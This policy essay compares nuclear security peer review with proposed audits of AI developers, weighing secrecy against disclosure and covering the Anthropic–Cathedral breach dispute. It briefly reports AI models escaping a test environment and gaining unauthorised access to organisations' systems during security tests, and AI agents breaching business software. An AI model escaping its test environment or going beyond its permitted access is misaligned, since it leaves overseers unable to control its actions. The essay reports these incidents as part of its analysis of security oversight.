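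Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body on 14 July 2026. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that he based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms, is funded by them and is supervised by a federal agency. AI companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to do so before deploying a model in the United States. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template.

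Nguyen and colleagues think such a body could work but see serious problems with the design. Companies would pay their own examiners, as banks and other issuers paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allied governments and the public might not trust an American body that industry funds. Few people outside the companies know how to test frontier models, the science of testing them is unsettled, and a company can currently decide how much to show outside testers. Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money away from the people who write the standards, and would tie multiyear funding to model access so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

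The proposal would also do little to protect model weights. Its tests measure what a model can do, not how well the company guards it, so a developer could pass all of them and still keep the weights on a badly protected server.

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation. Its rules would apply to developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its published safety framework and whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. Both checks are needed because a developer could fully comply with a framework that requires very little.

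ARI would let accredited private auditors help with the first check once enough of them exist, but the government would always decide whether a framework is adequate. Developers would pay the auditors through a fund that the regulator runs, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. In an emergency, senior officials could order a developer to stop training or using a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This emergency power comes closest to the one the NRC used at Peach Bottom.

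ARI's plan names five risks that a framework must address: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and AI systems acting outside human control. However, theft of model weights is not one of them. The regulator could add it later, and would have to for the plan to protect AI companies as nuclear security rules protect reactors.

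### Europe's security duty

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act already requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 gives the detail. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers it intends to stop. These must include at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The company must then choose defences against them and test whether those defences work, with help from outside reviewers where necessary.

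Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the legal duty applies to every provider the article covers. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines.

The arrangement is similar to the nuclear one, in which a short legal duty rests on voluntary guidance, except that an authority can punish the company. Each developer still in effect writes its own design basis threat, subject to the code's minimum, and the Act does not schedule regular security inspections. A company could therefore go years without an official examining its defences unless something went wrong.

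### Concealment, slow rules and sovereignty

Supporters of voluntary review reply that hosts hide their problems from auditors. Peach Bottom and the leaked test at Y-12 show that people do conceal things when a bad result could hurt them. But nobody seems to have compared what the same organisation tells an auditor with what it tells an invited reviewer, so the size of the difference is unknown. Auditors also depend less on candour, because they can require a company to hand over its access logs rather than rely on its description of them.

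It makes sense to punish concealment heavily and honest admissions lightly or not at all. Suppose it would cost a developer $10 million to admit and repair a weakness, and an auditor would discover a hidden one a quarter of the time. The developer would save money on average by hiding the weakness unless getting caught would cost more than $40 million. If the regulator also fined the developer $10 million for admitting the weakness, that threshold would rise to $80 million. ARI takes this approach to the reports it would require on automated AI research, where no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone.

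The complaint that rules lag behind attackers has better support. NTI observes that the 2011 edition of the IAEA's recommendations barely anticipated today's threats from cyber attacks, drones and AI. Attackers have since used drones in attempts on nuclear facilities in Ukraine, France and the Middle East. But a national regulator, unlike the IAEA, can update its rules without every member state's consent.

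A binding rule can also set an aim and leave the method open. The Stanley Foundation's workshop report notes that the NRC's rules on cyber security at nuclear plants took up less than two pages and were supplemented by hundreds of pages of guidance, which officials could adapt without changing the law. But a short rule gives a company more room to argue that it has complied.

The evidence is strongest for the third reply, that states refused binding nuclear inspections. Bunn, Roth and Tobey reported that Russia and some other countries with large nuclear stocks had sharply limited their cooperation, arguing that their nuclear security was their own business. According to the Stanley Foundation, some governments were also wary of giving the IAEA too much power. Even a binding duty may not achieve much. Parties to the amended Convention must tell the IAEA about their nuclear security laws,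 but only 73 of them, probably little more than half, had done so when NTI published *Strengthen legal frameworks to support nuclear security globally* (2023).

This is a strong argument against expecting an international inspectorate for AI soon, but a much weaker one against national rules, because companies are not sovereign. The same governments that turn away foreign inspectors send their own into nuclear plants. The number of missions required, a practical obstacle to wider nuclear review, also matters less for AI because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Nilsson and colleagues estimated that regular nuclear missions to every country that needed them would mean about 20 a year, when IPPAS had averaged 3.6.

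Competition makes the case for binding rules stronger in AI than it was among nuclear states. Tobey pointed out that a country that improves its nuclear security alone becomes somewhat safer and suffers no great disadvantage. An AI developer that slows its researchers with extra precautions may fall behind a rival that doesn't take them, so it has a reason to wait until a rule binds them both.

However, audits would create a new danger. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The same would be true of an auditor that kept records of how each company protects its weights, because a spy who stole those records might learn every company's weaknesses at once.

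## The case for secrecy, and what can be shared without helping attackers

An auditor's files, a review report, a workshop handout or an email between two security managers could all show a spy how a company protects its models. People who favour secrecy want AI developers to share very little of this information, and only with people the developers have vetted.

Supporters of secrecy argue that disclosing security details makes theft easier. Someone who wants to steal model weights must find out where the company keeps them, who can reach them and what would set off an alarm. Every wrong guess takes time and may give the thief away. A document that answers even one of these questions reduces the guessing, and the company may never learn that anyone misused it. A thief can also combine facts that look harmless alone. For example, a job advert may name the software a security team uses, and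 an engineer's conference talk may explain how the company divides its network.

Every recipient is also another place to steal from. Suppose each organisation that holds a confidential report has a 1% chance of losing it to a spy in a given year. If five organisations have copies, the chance that at least one loses it is about 5%. If 100 have copies, it is about 63%. A competent spy will target the recipient with the weakest security, even if the company that wrote the report has excellent security.

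Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026, when outsiders got access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company had offered only to selected users. A commentator quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) blamed a contractor and said that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". Another told Fortune (2026) that if people from an online forum could get in, China already had, though this is a guess. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but a spy could reach a shared security report by the same kind of route. The limited release also did some good, since Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox.

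Finally, AI developers buy some of their software from the same suppliers, so a weakness at one company may exist at others. If an attacker spends $5 million finding a way into one developer and the same method works on five, the cost falls to $1 million per developer. Shared standards create a similar risk. In November 2026, researchers at the firm Alt Security described dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. They did not report breaking into Anthropic. According to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), fixes were available for the five flaws the researchers had made public, but many of those they had reported privately still had none. Publishing full details of the unfixed flaws would have helped attackers target many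 companies at once.

Some empirical evidence also supports caution. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws disclosed publicly with attacks on flaws disclosed through limited channels. After public disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. This is good evidence against publishing unfixed flaws, but it has little bearing on less dangerous information, such as how a company trains its guards.

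### What nuclear operators keep to themselves

Nuclear operators accept much of the case for secrecy. The IAEA has an Implementing Guide, No. 23-G, on the security of nuclear information. Operators may withhold the design basis threat and their guards' response times even from IPPAS reviewers.

The IAEA brochure of 100 good practices describes some everyday methods countries use to protect such information. At one site, staff, contractors and visitors need approval to take information assets off the premises. Another allows data to enter and leave its isolated networks only on dedicated memory sticks. A third has clear rules for storing, sending, copying and destroying sensitive documents.

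Yet the IAEA publishes its recommendations on physical protection, even though thieves can read them. Nilsson and colleagues observed that national rules can usually be shared, while the procedures of individual sites are usually kept secret. For example, a rule requiring alarms can be public, but only a few people should know where a site's alarms are.

Too much secrecy can also hurt defenders, because they can't prepare for threats they haven't heard about. IPPAS reviewers praised one country's new organisation, which centralised staff vetting and helped remove barriers to sharing threat information with other ministries. Another country had built a secure platform on which its agencies could exchange classified information.

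### Kerckhoffs's principle

Computer security specialists traditionally answer people who rely on secrecy with a principle from 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learned exactly how it worked. Only the key, a short piece of secret information, should have to stay secret, because an army can change keys much faster than it can replace every cipher machine.

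In modern encryption, the method is public, so experts everywhere can look for mistakes in it, while each user's key is private. Knowing the method does not help an attacker guess the key. A common key length is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a computer trying a trillion keys a second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all.

Kerckhoffs's principle, which people sometimes cite as an objection to all secrecy, relies on a key that is very hard to guess and easy to replace. Many defences have no such key. If thieves learn that a site's guards need ten minutes to reach the vault, the site can't change that response time by the next morning.

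The principle still gives security managers a useful test, which is to ask how quickly they could replace whatever a document reveals if it leaked. A new password takes minutes, but a new network layout might take months and a new building years. The longer the replacement would take, the more carefully they should guard the document. They should also worry about any defence that would become useless once an attacker understood it, because an employee who leaves may already understand it well.

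### When disclosure helps defenders

The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when openness is better than secrecy. Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a famous slogan of the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that each slogan suits different circumstances. Disclosure can help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It can also help defenders, by teaching them how to fix a weakness and alerting more of them to it. Swire combined these two effects into four cases, illustrated here with examples from AI security:

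| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: the address of a company's head office | Open source: the design of a widely used encryption method |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: the route of a guard's patrol | Information sharing: signs that a particular group of hackers is active |

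Swire then explained why computer security often differs from guarding a military base. A hidden defence works best the first time someone attacks it. Secrecy loses value if attackers can easily try again, learn a lot from each attempt and share what they learn, though less so if defenders can change the defence before the next attempt. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* pointed out that the model ranks these conditions only as high or low. A simple calculation, however, shows how much they can matter.

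Secrecy is very valuable for a guarded vault with a hidden sensor that catches nine out of ten burglars who don't know about it. Failure means arrest, so a burglar gets one attempt and a 10% chance of success. If the operator published the sensor's position, a competent burglar could avoid it. A burglar who gets caught learns the position too late to use it, and the operator can move the sensor before anyone else tries.

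A networked system might have a hidden filter that blocks nine out of ten attacks. An attacker on another continent can try 50 times in an afternoon at almost no cost. Even if the attacker learned nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one attack would get through is more than 99%. Keeping the filter's design secret barely slows this attacker, while showing it to outside experts might produce a better filter.

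Attackers can keep trying to get through an AI developer's login pages and email, which face the internet. Someone who has already broken in can't experiment as freely, because any step may set off an alarm that could end the operation. Swire treated surveillance as a case where secrecy greatly helps the defender, and the same reasoning applies to alarms inside a company's network.

*Gaming Security by Obscurity* disputes Kerckhoffs's principle and the common belief that a defender has to guard every route while an attacker needs only one. That belief is at least partly wrong inside a well-monitored network, where an intruder has to avoid every alarm because any one of them can alert the defender. The defender loses this advantage if the intruder knows where all the alarms are.

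Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, objected to Swire's comparison between computers and buildings. Writing on a mailing list, he called the two fundamentally different and asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" An owner would notice the theft of a chair, he argued (Aitel, 2004). This good objection applies directly to model weights. A vault operator normally knows when a burglar has been inside and can change the locks, but a developer that fails to notice an intruder will change nothing before the next visit.

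Aitel also argued that attackers can run any program as many times as they need to. Swire replied that they can't when the program runs on someone else's system and they lack continuous access. A thief can buy a commercial security product and practise defeating it at home, but can't do that with alarm rules that an AI developer wrote for itself. AI companies should therefore be careful about naming the products they use, even excellent ones.

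Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders use a system, nobody can reach the defenders among them privately, and no authority can order them to install a fix. Only the third condition clearly applies to the leading AI developers. There are few of them, and they can check one another's identities, so a private warning could reach nearly everyone who needs it. This is a strong argument for secrecy, because publication would add less than it does for software with millions of unknown users.

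However, AI is making it harder to keep a weakness secret for long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will give suppliers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before disclosing it, and 45 days for less serious ones, down from 90. Suppliers can have longer for software that is hard to update, such as software used in critical infrastructure. Anthropic says that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that models can also help write the fix. If Anthropic is right, secrecy will last only a few weeks, and it will help defenders only if they make repairs in that time.

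### How nuclear states share part of what they learn

Nuclear states balance secrecy and openness by giving different amounts of detail to different people. The full report of an IPPAS mission stays with the host and a few IAEA staff. In 2016 the IAEA set up a database of good practices that reviewers had found. According to the IAEA, a practice is added only with the host's permission, and only contacts designated by governments can read the database. By the end of 2019 it held 532 practices from 90 missions.

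In 2023 the IAEA made 100 practices from the database public. Its staff first removed sensitive information about particular countries and edited the descriptions for a general audience. Of the 100 practices, 28 concern nuclear facilities and 16 concern computer security.

The published versions are very general. One reads, "Duress devices have been strategically located", meaning that staff can secretly call for help if threatened. Another site "has a policy to effectively limit the number and type of vehicles" in its protected area. A third entry describes "a comprehensive centralized computer security monitoring centre". A thief would learn from the first entry only that an unnamed site has panic buttons. A security manager can still use the list to check whether their own site lacks anything obvious, but would need to ask someone how many buttons to install and where.

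A few entries give more detail without doing any harm, including two ideas that other organisations could copy from a one-sentence description. One operator handed out playing cards printed with 52 good practices to encourage employees to report safety and security problems. Another site has a test environment that mirrors its real computer systems, so specialists can attack the copy aggressively without endangering the plant.

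Governments can also publish findings about their national systems, as the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada have done. Others have disclosed less. In the IAEA brochure, Hiroyuki Sugawara of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority said that after the findings of a 2015 mission, Japan decided to strengthen computer security and hire more inspectors who understood it. Elham Al Fares, who directs Kuwait's Radiation Protection Department, said reviewers had found that government bodies had overlapping duties and that it was unclear which was responsible. Both officials disclosed real shortcomings without revealing how an attacker could get into a building.

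The main gap in this arrangement is that the database covers only what countries do well. At a 2013 seminar in France, countries that had hosted missions proposed wider access to the results. Nilsson and colleagues suggested that the IAEA could pick out findings, recommendations and observations that nobody could trace to a country or site. The database does this for good practices, but there seems to be no similar list of common failings. A manager might learn more from hearing that many sites forget to cancel old passes than from hearing that one site cancels them promptly.

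AI developers would find it harder to share such a list anonymously. IPPAS has visited so many countries that a reader can't easily guess which one an entry describes. If there were only five companies, a random guess would be right one time in five, and a detail about a company's offices or computers could identify it. So besides removing the names, an editor could include examples from cloud providers, chip designers and banks, and wait until several companies had reported the same problem before listing it.

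### Who should receive which knowledge

AI developers can also use Swire's two effects to decide who should receive different kinds of security knowledge. The table sorts eight kinds by how much they would help an attacker and how much they would help other defenders. These are judgements, and a company with unusual systems might reasonably change some of them.

| Knowledge | Help to attackers | Help to other defenders | Widest audience |
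|---|---|---|---|
| Control objectives | Very low | High | Public |
| Survey methods | Very low | High | Public |
| Accounts of fixed incidents | Low | High | Public |
| Attacker indicators | High | High, but brief | Vetted group |
| Staff vetting criteria | Moderate | Moderate | Vetted group |
| Network layouts | High | Low | Reviewers only |
| Detection thresholds | Very high | Low | Nobody outside |
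| Unfixed weaknesses | Very high | Usually low | Nobody outside, except whoever must fix them |

Control objectives state what a defence should achieve, for example that no employee acting alone can copy a model's weights. Any serious thief would already assume that a company tries to prevent this. Publishing the objectives lets customers and governments see what the company has promised, and lets smaller developers adopt them. A company with weak objectives might find publication embarrassing, but that isn't a security reason to keep them secret.

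**Survey methods** are also safe to publish, and the IAEA has published guidance on assessing security culture. A thief gains nothing from knowing that a company asks employees whether they would challenge a stranger. The company should keep the answers secret, though, because they may show which team is careless. It should also keep the questions in any knowledge test secret until everyone has taken it, as the leaked test at Y-12 showed.

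**Accounts of fixed incidents** can show other companies what to look for. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) described how Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. It was published nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, and OpenAI's disclosure may well have made it easier for Anthropic to be honest about its incidents. Anthropic also encouraged other developers to review their records.

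An incident counts as fixed only when everyone exposed to the same problem has had time to deal with it. If the cause was a flaw in commercial software, the company that was attacked may repair its own copy months before other customers do. Anthropic has a sensible policy for flaws in other people's software, which is to wait 30 days after a fix becomes available before sharing the full technical details.

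**Attacker indicators** are traces that help defenders recognise a particular attacker, such as the internet addresses it uses or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. They are useful to any company that attacker might target next. But if a developer publishes them, the attacker can see what defenders have noticed and switch to new addresses within hours. If the developer shares them only with a vetted group, such as the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the group can use them while they still work. Publishing them does little harm once the attacker has moved on.

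It is harder to decide whether **staff vetting criteria** are safe to share. A foreign intelligence service that knew exactly what a company looked for could choose a recruit who would pass. But applicants should know in general what the company will check, and unfair criteria, such as suspicion of a particular nationality, are less likely to be corrected if nobody outside the company sees them. The company could publish the kinds of checks it makes and discuss the detailed criteria only with a vetted group, whose members could compare which checks find anything. Similarly, one of the IAEA's published practices describes a site that requires greater trustworthiness from people with greater access, but doesn't describe how the site judges trustworthiness.

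**Network layouts** show where a company keeps its weights and which systems connect to them. These details would help a thief a great deal but would be of little use to other developers, whose networks are different. Reviewers need to see the layout to judge whether an intruder in the email system could reach the weights, but they could study it on the company's premises and leave without a copy. The same applies to the names of security products, since a thief could buy the products and practise getting past them.

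**Detection thresholds** determine how much unusual activity sets off an alarm. Suppose a company's system raises an alarm when someone transfers more than 100 gigabytes in a day, and a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. A thief who knew the limit could take 99 gigabytes a day and finish in 11 days without setting off the alarm. Without knowing the limit, the thief might take only 10 gigabytes a day to be safe. The theft would then last 100 days, giving the company many more chances to notice.

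Reviewers don't need these thresholds, because they can test the alarm. With the company's permission, they could copy a large harmless file and see whether anyone responds and how soon. This would tell them more than a written threshold, since nobody may be watching the alarm. The test would give them a rough idea of the threshold, but the company could change it the same evening.

Details of **unfixed weaknesses** should go only to the people who can fix them. Reviewers who discover a weakness should tell only the host, who may need to pass it on to a software supplier. If other developers use the same software, the supplier could privately advise them to take a precaution, such as restricting access to it for a few days, without explaining the flaw. Even this advice would give a well-informed attacker a clue, so the supplier should send it to as few people as possible and release a fix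 quickly.

This kind of secrecy needs a deadline, because it also protects managers who keep putting off repairs. Anthropic plans to contact an outside coordinator if a supplier hasn't answered its report of a flaw within 15 days, and it has a seven-day deadline for disclosing flaws that attackers are already using. Deadlines can slip, however. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. For a weakness in its own systems, a developer could set a date after which the security team must tell the board, which can demand a repair without giving attackers any information.

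Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which Swire examined in a later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A developer may legitimately want to hide a training method from its rivals, but a manager can easily describe a commercial secret, or an embarrassing mistake, as a security matter. Anyone who wants to withhold a document on security grounds should have to explain what an attacker could do with it. If they can't, the company should justify the secrecy on other grounds or share the document.

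### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

Outsiders sometimes find a developer's weaknesses before its reviewers do, and the two sides may then disagree about what happened. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral worked under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems and report what they find. The agents got in through ordinary commercial software for tasks such as sales and personnel management, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

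Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said the startup had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic told the Washington Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that "we shut off their access the same day" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the commercial products. Both accounts of the timing could be true if Cathedral counted only the successful part.

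Anthropic and Cathedral disagreed more sharply about Cathedral's conduct. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Post's coverage, reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, exaggerating its findings' importance for national security and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

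Each company had reasons to describe the episode in its own favor. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, sells security tools to government agencies and businesses, so a dramatic result is good advertising. Anthropic was less than a month from going public, at a valuation Matthews puts at about $2 trillion. Neither company had published enough for outsiders to settle the argument about the rules.

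Better arrangements before the test could have prevented much of this. The developer and the testers should agree in writing which systems are open to testing. The agreement should cover suppliers' software, because a developer can authorize attacks only on its own systems.

The developer and the testers should also agree where the testers must stop. The developer could place a harmless marked file in each important system, so that testers could prove they had gained access by retrieving it, without opening confidential files. Agreed limits matter more when the testers use AI agents, which may take thousands of actions while their operators are doing something else. The testers should give the developer a complete log of those actions to compare with its own records. If the two sides still disagreed, an independent specialist could review both sets of records, and that review would be better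 evidence than either company's public statements.

Cathedral handled publication fairly carefully. It reported its findings through Anthropic's programme earlier in October, told the suppliers about the flaws, and withheld the suppliers' names from the public for security reasons. The general lesson, that an intruder can get into an AI developer through its business software, was safe to publish because capable attackers surely knew it already. Other companies could act on it by checking what their sales and personnel systems connect to.

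A senior official said that people had been passing the report around inside the government. Every copy that contained technical details would have created another chance for someone to steal them. Officials who only needed to understand the risk could have received a summary instead.

Other developers had good reason to want the suppliers' names. Anthropic switched off the affected products until the suppliers confirmed the fixes, and it found no sign that anyone except Cathedral had used the flaws. The suppliers' other customers would need to know which products were affected before they could search their own records for intruders. The suppliers could have told their customers privately as soon as the fixes were ready, and let Cathedral publish the names a few weeks later.

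## Whether voluntary review makes nuclear sites more secure

Every confidential review gives a few more people knowledge that could help a thief, so a review is worthwhile only if it makes sites more secure. Supporters of IPPAS can show that governments request reviews and sometimes act on them. They have much less evidence that reviewed sites became harder to rob or sabotage, partly because nobody seems to have measured this.

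### How many reviews take place

By October 2016 the IAEA had carried out 74 missions in 46 states, according to Nilsson and colleagues. By September 2023 it had carried out 100 in 60 countries. Missions reported since then bring the total to about 110 by the end of 2025. They include 2025 visits to Bangladesh and, for the first time, Kenya, both listed in the *Hiroshima Report 2026*, the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's yearly survey of nuclear policy in 27 countries.

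| Period | Missions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to October 2016 | 74 | 3.6 |
| October 2016 to September 2023 | 26 | 3.8 |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 5 | 5 |
| Target proposed by Nilsson and colleagues | – | about 20 |

Nilsson and colleagues arrived at the target of 20 missions a year by assuming a review every five years for each of 56 countries with nuclear programmes, plus about ten missions a year for countries that have only strong radioactive sources. At five missions a year, the agency would need about 11 years to visit the 56 nuclear countries once, even if it went nowhere else. The target covers only reviews of national systems. More than 700 individual sites would be candidates for in-depth reviews.

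The IAEA also reviews countries' Integrated Nuclear Security Sustainability Plans. In the year to June 2025 it held 15 of these missions, three times the number of IPPAS missions. But a mission that reviews a planning document is unlikely to find a physical defect at a particular site, such as a hole in a fence.

Missions are also unevenly spread. Of the first 100, 60 went to Europe and 11 to Africa. Romania has had four, in 1997, 2002, 2012 and 2024. Nuclear Engineering International's *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security* describes the most recent. Some of the 27 countries in the Hiroshima survey have never hosted a mission. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, said in September 2025 that it would receive one during 2026.

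A shortage of reviewers would make faster growth difficult. More than 250 specialists took part in the first 100 missions. With five to nine people on each team, those missions had roughly 500 to 900 places, so the average reviewer served two to four times in 27 years. Twenty missions a year would have 100 to 180 places to fill. In 2016, Nilsson and colleagues found too few qualified people and no certification. They suggested that national nuclear security training centres could prepare reviewers and help certify them.

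### What governments did with the advice

The most specific legal change credited to an IPPAS mission took ten years. IPPAS reviewers visited Canada in 2015, and Canada published revised nuclear security rules in October 2025. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, Canada made some of the changes, including security awareness training for new employees, in response to the mission's proposals. Operators must now also promote security culture and protect sensitive information, which the old rules did not explicitly require.

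Canada might have made many of these changes anyway, since cyber attacks have given every nuclear regulator a reason to revise its rules. The mission probably helped officials decide what to include. But a ten-year delay would be far too long for an AI developer.

Follow-up missions should provide better evidence, because reviewers come back to see what the host has done. Switzerland had its first mission in 2018 and a follow-up in late 2023. The second team visited sites including two nuclear power plants, a nuclear waste store and a hospital. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the team found "significant progress" on the earlier findings, but the announcement did not give the number of recommendations that Switzerland had carried out. The phrase could reasonably describe a host that had completed 12 of 20 recommendations or one that had completed 18.

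In May 2024 Switzerland released the IAEA's *IPPAS Follow-up Mission Report* (2024) with the confidential passages removed. Publication is helpful, but readers cannot tell how serious the missing findings were. It is also hard to say how much of the progress was due to the reviewers, because Switzerland was already carrying out its own 2020–2028 plan to protect strong radioactive sources from theft and sabotage. *IPPAS Mission*, from the country's public health office (FOPH), describes the 2023 review as a milestone in that plan.

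Only 22 of the first 100 missions were follow-ups, so at least 38 of the 60 host countries had never received one by September 2023. Some had hosted their first mission too recently to expect one. But the IAEA had earlier counted 22 follow-ups among 96 missions, so none of the next four was a follow-up.

Japan's experience with a nuclear safety review shows why follow-up visits matter. International reviewers assessed its nuclear regulators in 2007, but the usual return visit did not take place. Japan had not carried out their recommendations when the earthquake and tsunami struck in 2011, according to Swissinfo. Carrying them out might not have prevented the Fukushima accident, but a return visit would at least have made the delay harder to overlook. Japan did invite reviewers back after a 2015 nuclear security mission, and the follow-up team examined how it had responded to that mission's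 recommendations (IAEA, 2018).

The Hiroshima survey calls it common practice to publish a mission report with the sensitive parts removed. That seems overstated, as only seven of the 27 countries surveyed had done so. The seven are Australia, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, none of which has nuclear weapons.

The IAEA says its review missions have led to "tangible improvements" around the world. This is very likely true of some missions, such as those to Finland and Japan. But a list of successes does not show how often hosts ignored the advice, or whether the changes they made would have stopped an attacker.

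### Pelindaba, Doel and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Serious incidents are another way to judge reviews, as long as it is clear which came first. In November 2007, armed men got through the electrified fence at Pelindaba, a South African nuclear site that stored weapons-grade uranium. They reached the emergency control centre, shot an employee and escaped. A second armed group tried to enter the site the same night. Neither group reached the uranium, and nobody has publicly established what they were after. South Africa then invited IAEA security specialists, who visited early in 2008.

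In August 2014, an insider who was never identified drained lubricating oil from the turbine at Belgium's Doel-4 reactor. The turbine overheated, and the reactor was shut down for months. An IPPAS team came to Belgium near the end of that year. Missions take months to arrange, so Belgium had probably begun planning this one before the sabotage.

Both of these visits followed incidents, so a simple comparison between countries could be misleading. If a frightening incident makes a government more willing to invite reviewers, countries that host missions may have worse records than those that do not, even if the missions help.

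The reviewers' influence in Belgium is also hard to separate from that of the sabotage, which itself led to tighter rules. Another major change, the move to armed guards, came about a year after the mission, apparently in response to the Paris attacks. If the reviewers had already recommended armed guards, their report may have made the decision easier.

Security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a large Japanese nuclear power plant, came to light after an IPPAS review. The IPPAS team visited the plant in 2018, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews nuclear security in Japan*. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's pass to enter the plant's main control room. The owner, TEPCO, later disclosed that equipment for detecting intruders had broken down and that the substitute measures were inadequate. In April 2021 Japan's regulator barred TEPCO from moving nuclear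 fuel at the plant. The ban prevented TEPCO from restarting the reactors and lasted until December 2023.

This is evidence against relying on a mission alone, though it does not prove that the 2018 team did poor work. The equipment may have been in good order during the visit, or the reviewers may have warned of problems that TEPCO then neglected. Either way, the visit was not enough to keep the plant secure two years later. Unlike the reviewers, the regulator could keep the plant idle until TEPCO improved.

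### Why countries are hard to compare

Comparing countries that have hosted missions with countries that have not would not reliably show whether the missions improve security. A government that invites foreign specialists may already care more about security than one that refuses, and would probably have improved more even without their help. Governments that invite reviewers after a scandal would bias the comparison the other way, making missions look less effective than they are, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

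The effect of reviews is also hard to separate from that of other changes made around the same time. During the years of the Nuclear Security Summits, more countries requested peer reviews, the IAEA's security funding rose, and the agency issued new guidance, according to The Foreign Service Journal. If a country got new alarms, passed a new law and hosted a review within two years, its security could have improved even if the review contributed nothing.

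Governments were also removing the material that thieves would most want. By the end of 2024, according to the Hiroshima survey, 109 research reactors and facilities for making medical isotopes had switched from highly enriched uranium to less dangerous fuel or shut down. Countries had removed 6,934 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from 48 states and Taiwan. Because this material can't be stolen from a site that no longer has it, even if security there is poor, anyone studying the effect of reviews on theft would have to account for how much material was left to steal.

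*Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials* (Holgate, 2025) gives these permanent reductions as one reason leaders lost interest. Holgate, a former US ambassador to the IAEA, described nuclear security as "in a phase of regression" almost a decade after the summits ended. The pace of IPPAS missions did not slow over the same period. If Holgate is right, continued reviews were not enough to prevent the decline, though they might have slowed it.

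The IAEA's database of lost, stolen and smuggled material provides limited evidence about security at nuclear sites, because most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources used in industry or medicine. It contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Among all incidents up to the end of 2024, the Hiroshima survey counts only 13 involving highly enriched uranium and three involving plutonium.

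More than half of the thefts, and nearly 70% of those in the past decade, happened during authorised transport. A mission that looked only at a nuclear power plant would do little to prevent these. Governments also decide what to report to the database. A successful review could make a country's figures look worse, because better detection may lead it to find and report more losses.

Even with perfect reporting, there would be too few serious incidents to show reliably whether reviews work. Suppose a nuclear country suffers a serious theft or act of sabotage once every 50 years on average, and reviews cut this risk in half. If researchers followed 56 countries for ten years, half of them with reviews, they should expect five or six incidents in the countries without reviews and about three in the countries with them. With numbers this small, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that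 the reviewed countries had at least as many incidents as the others, and researchers might wrongly conclude that reviews were useless.

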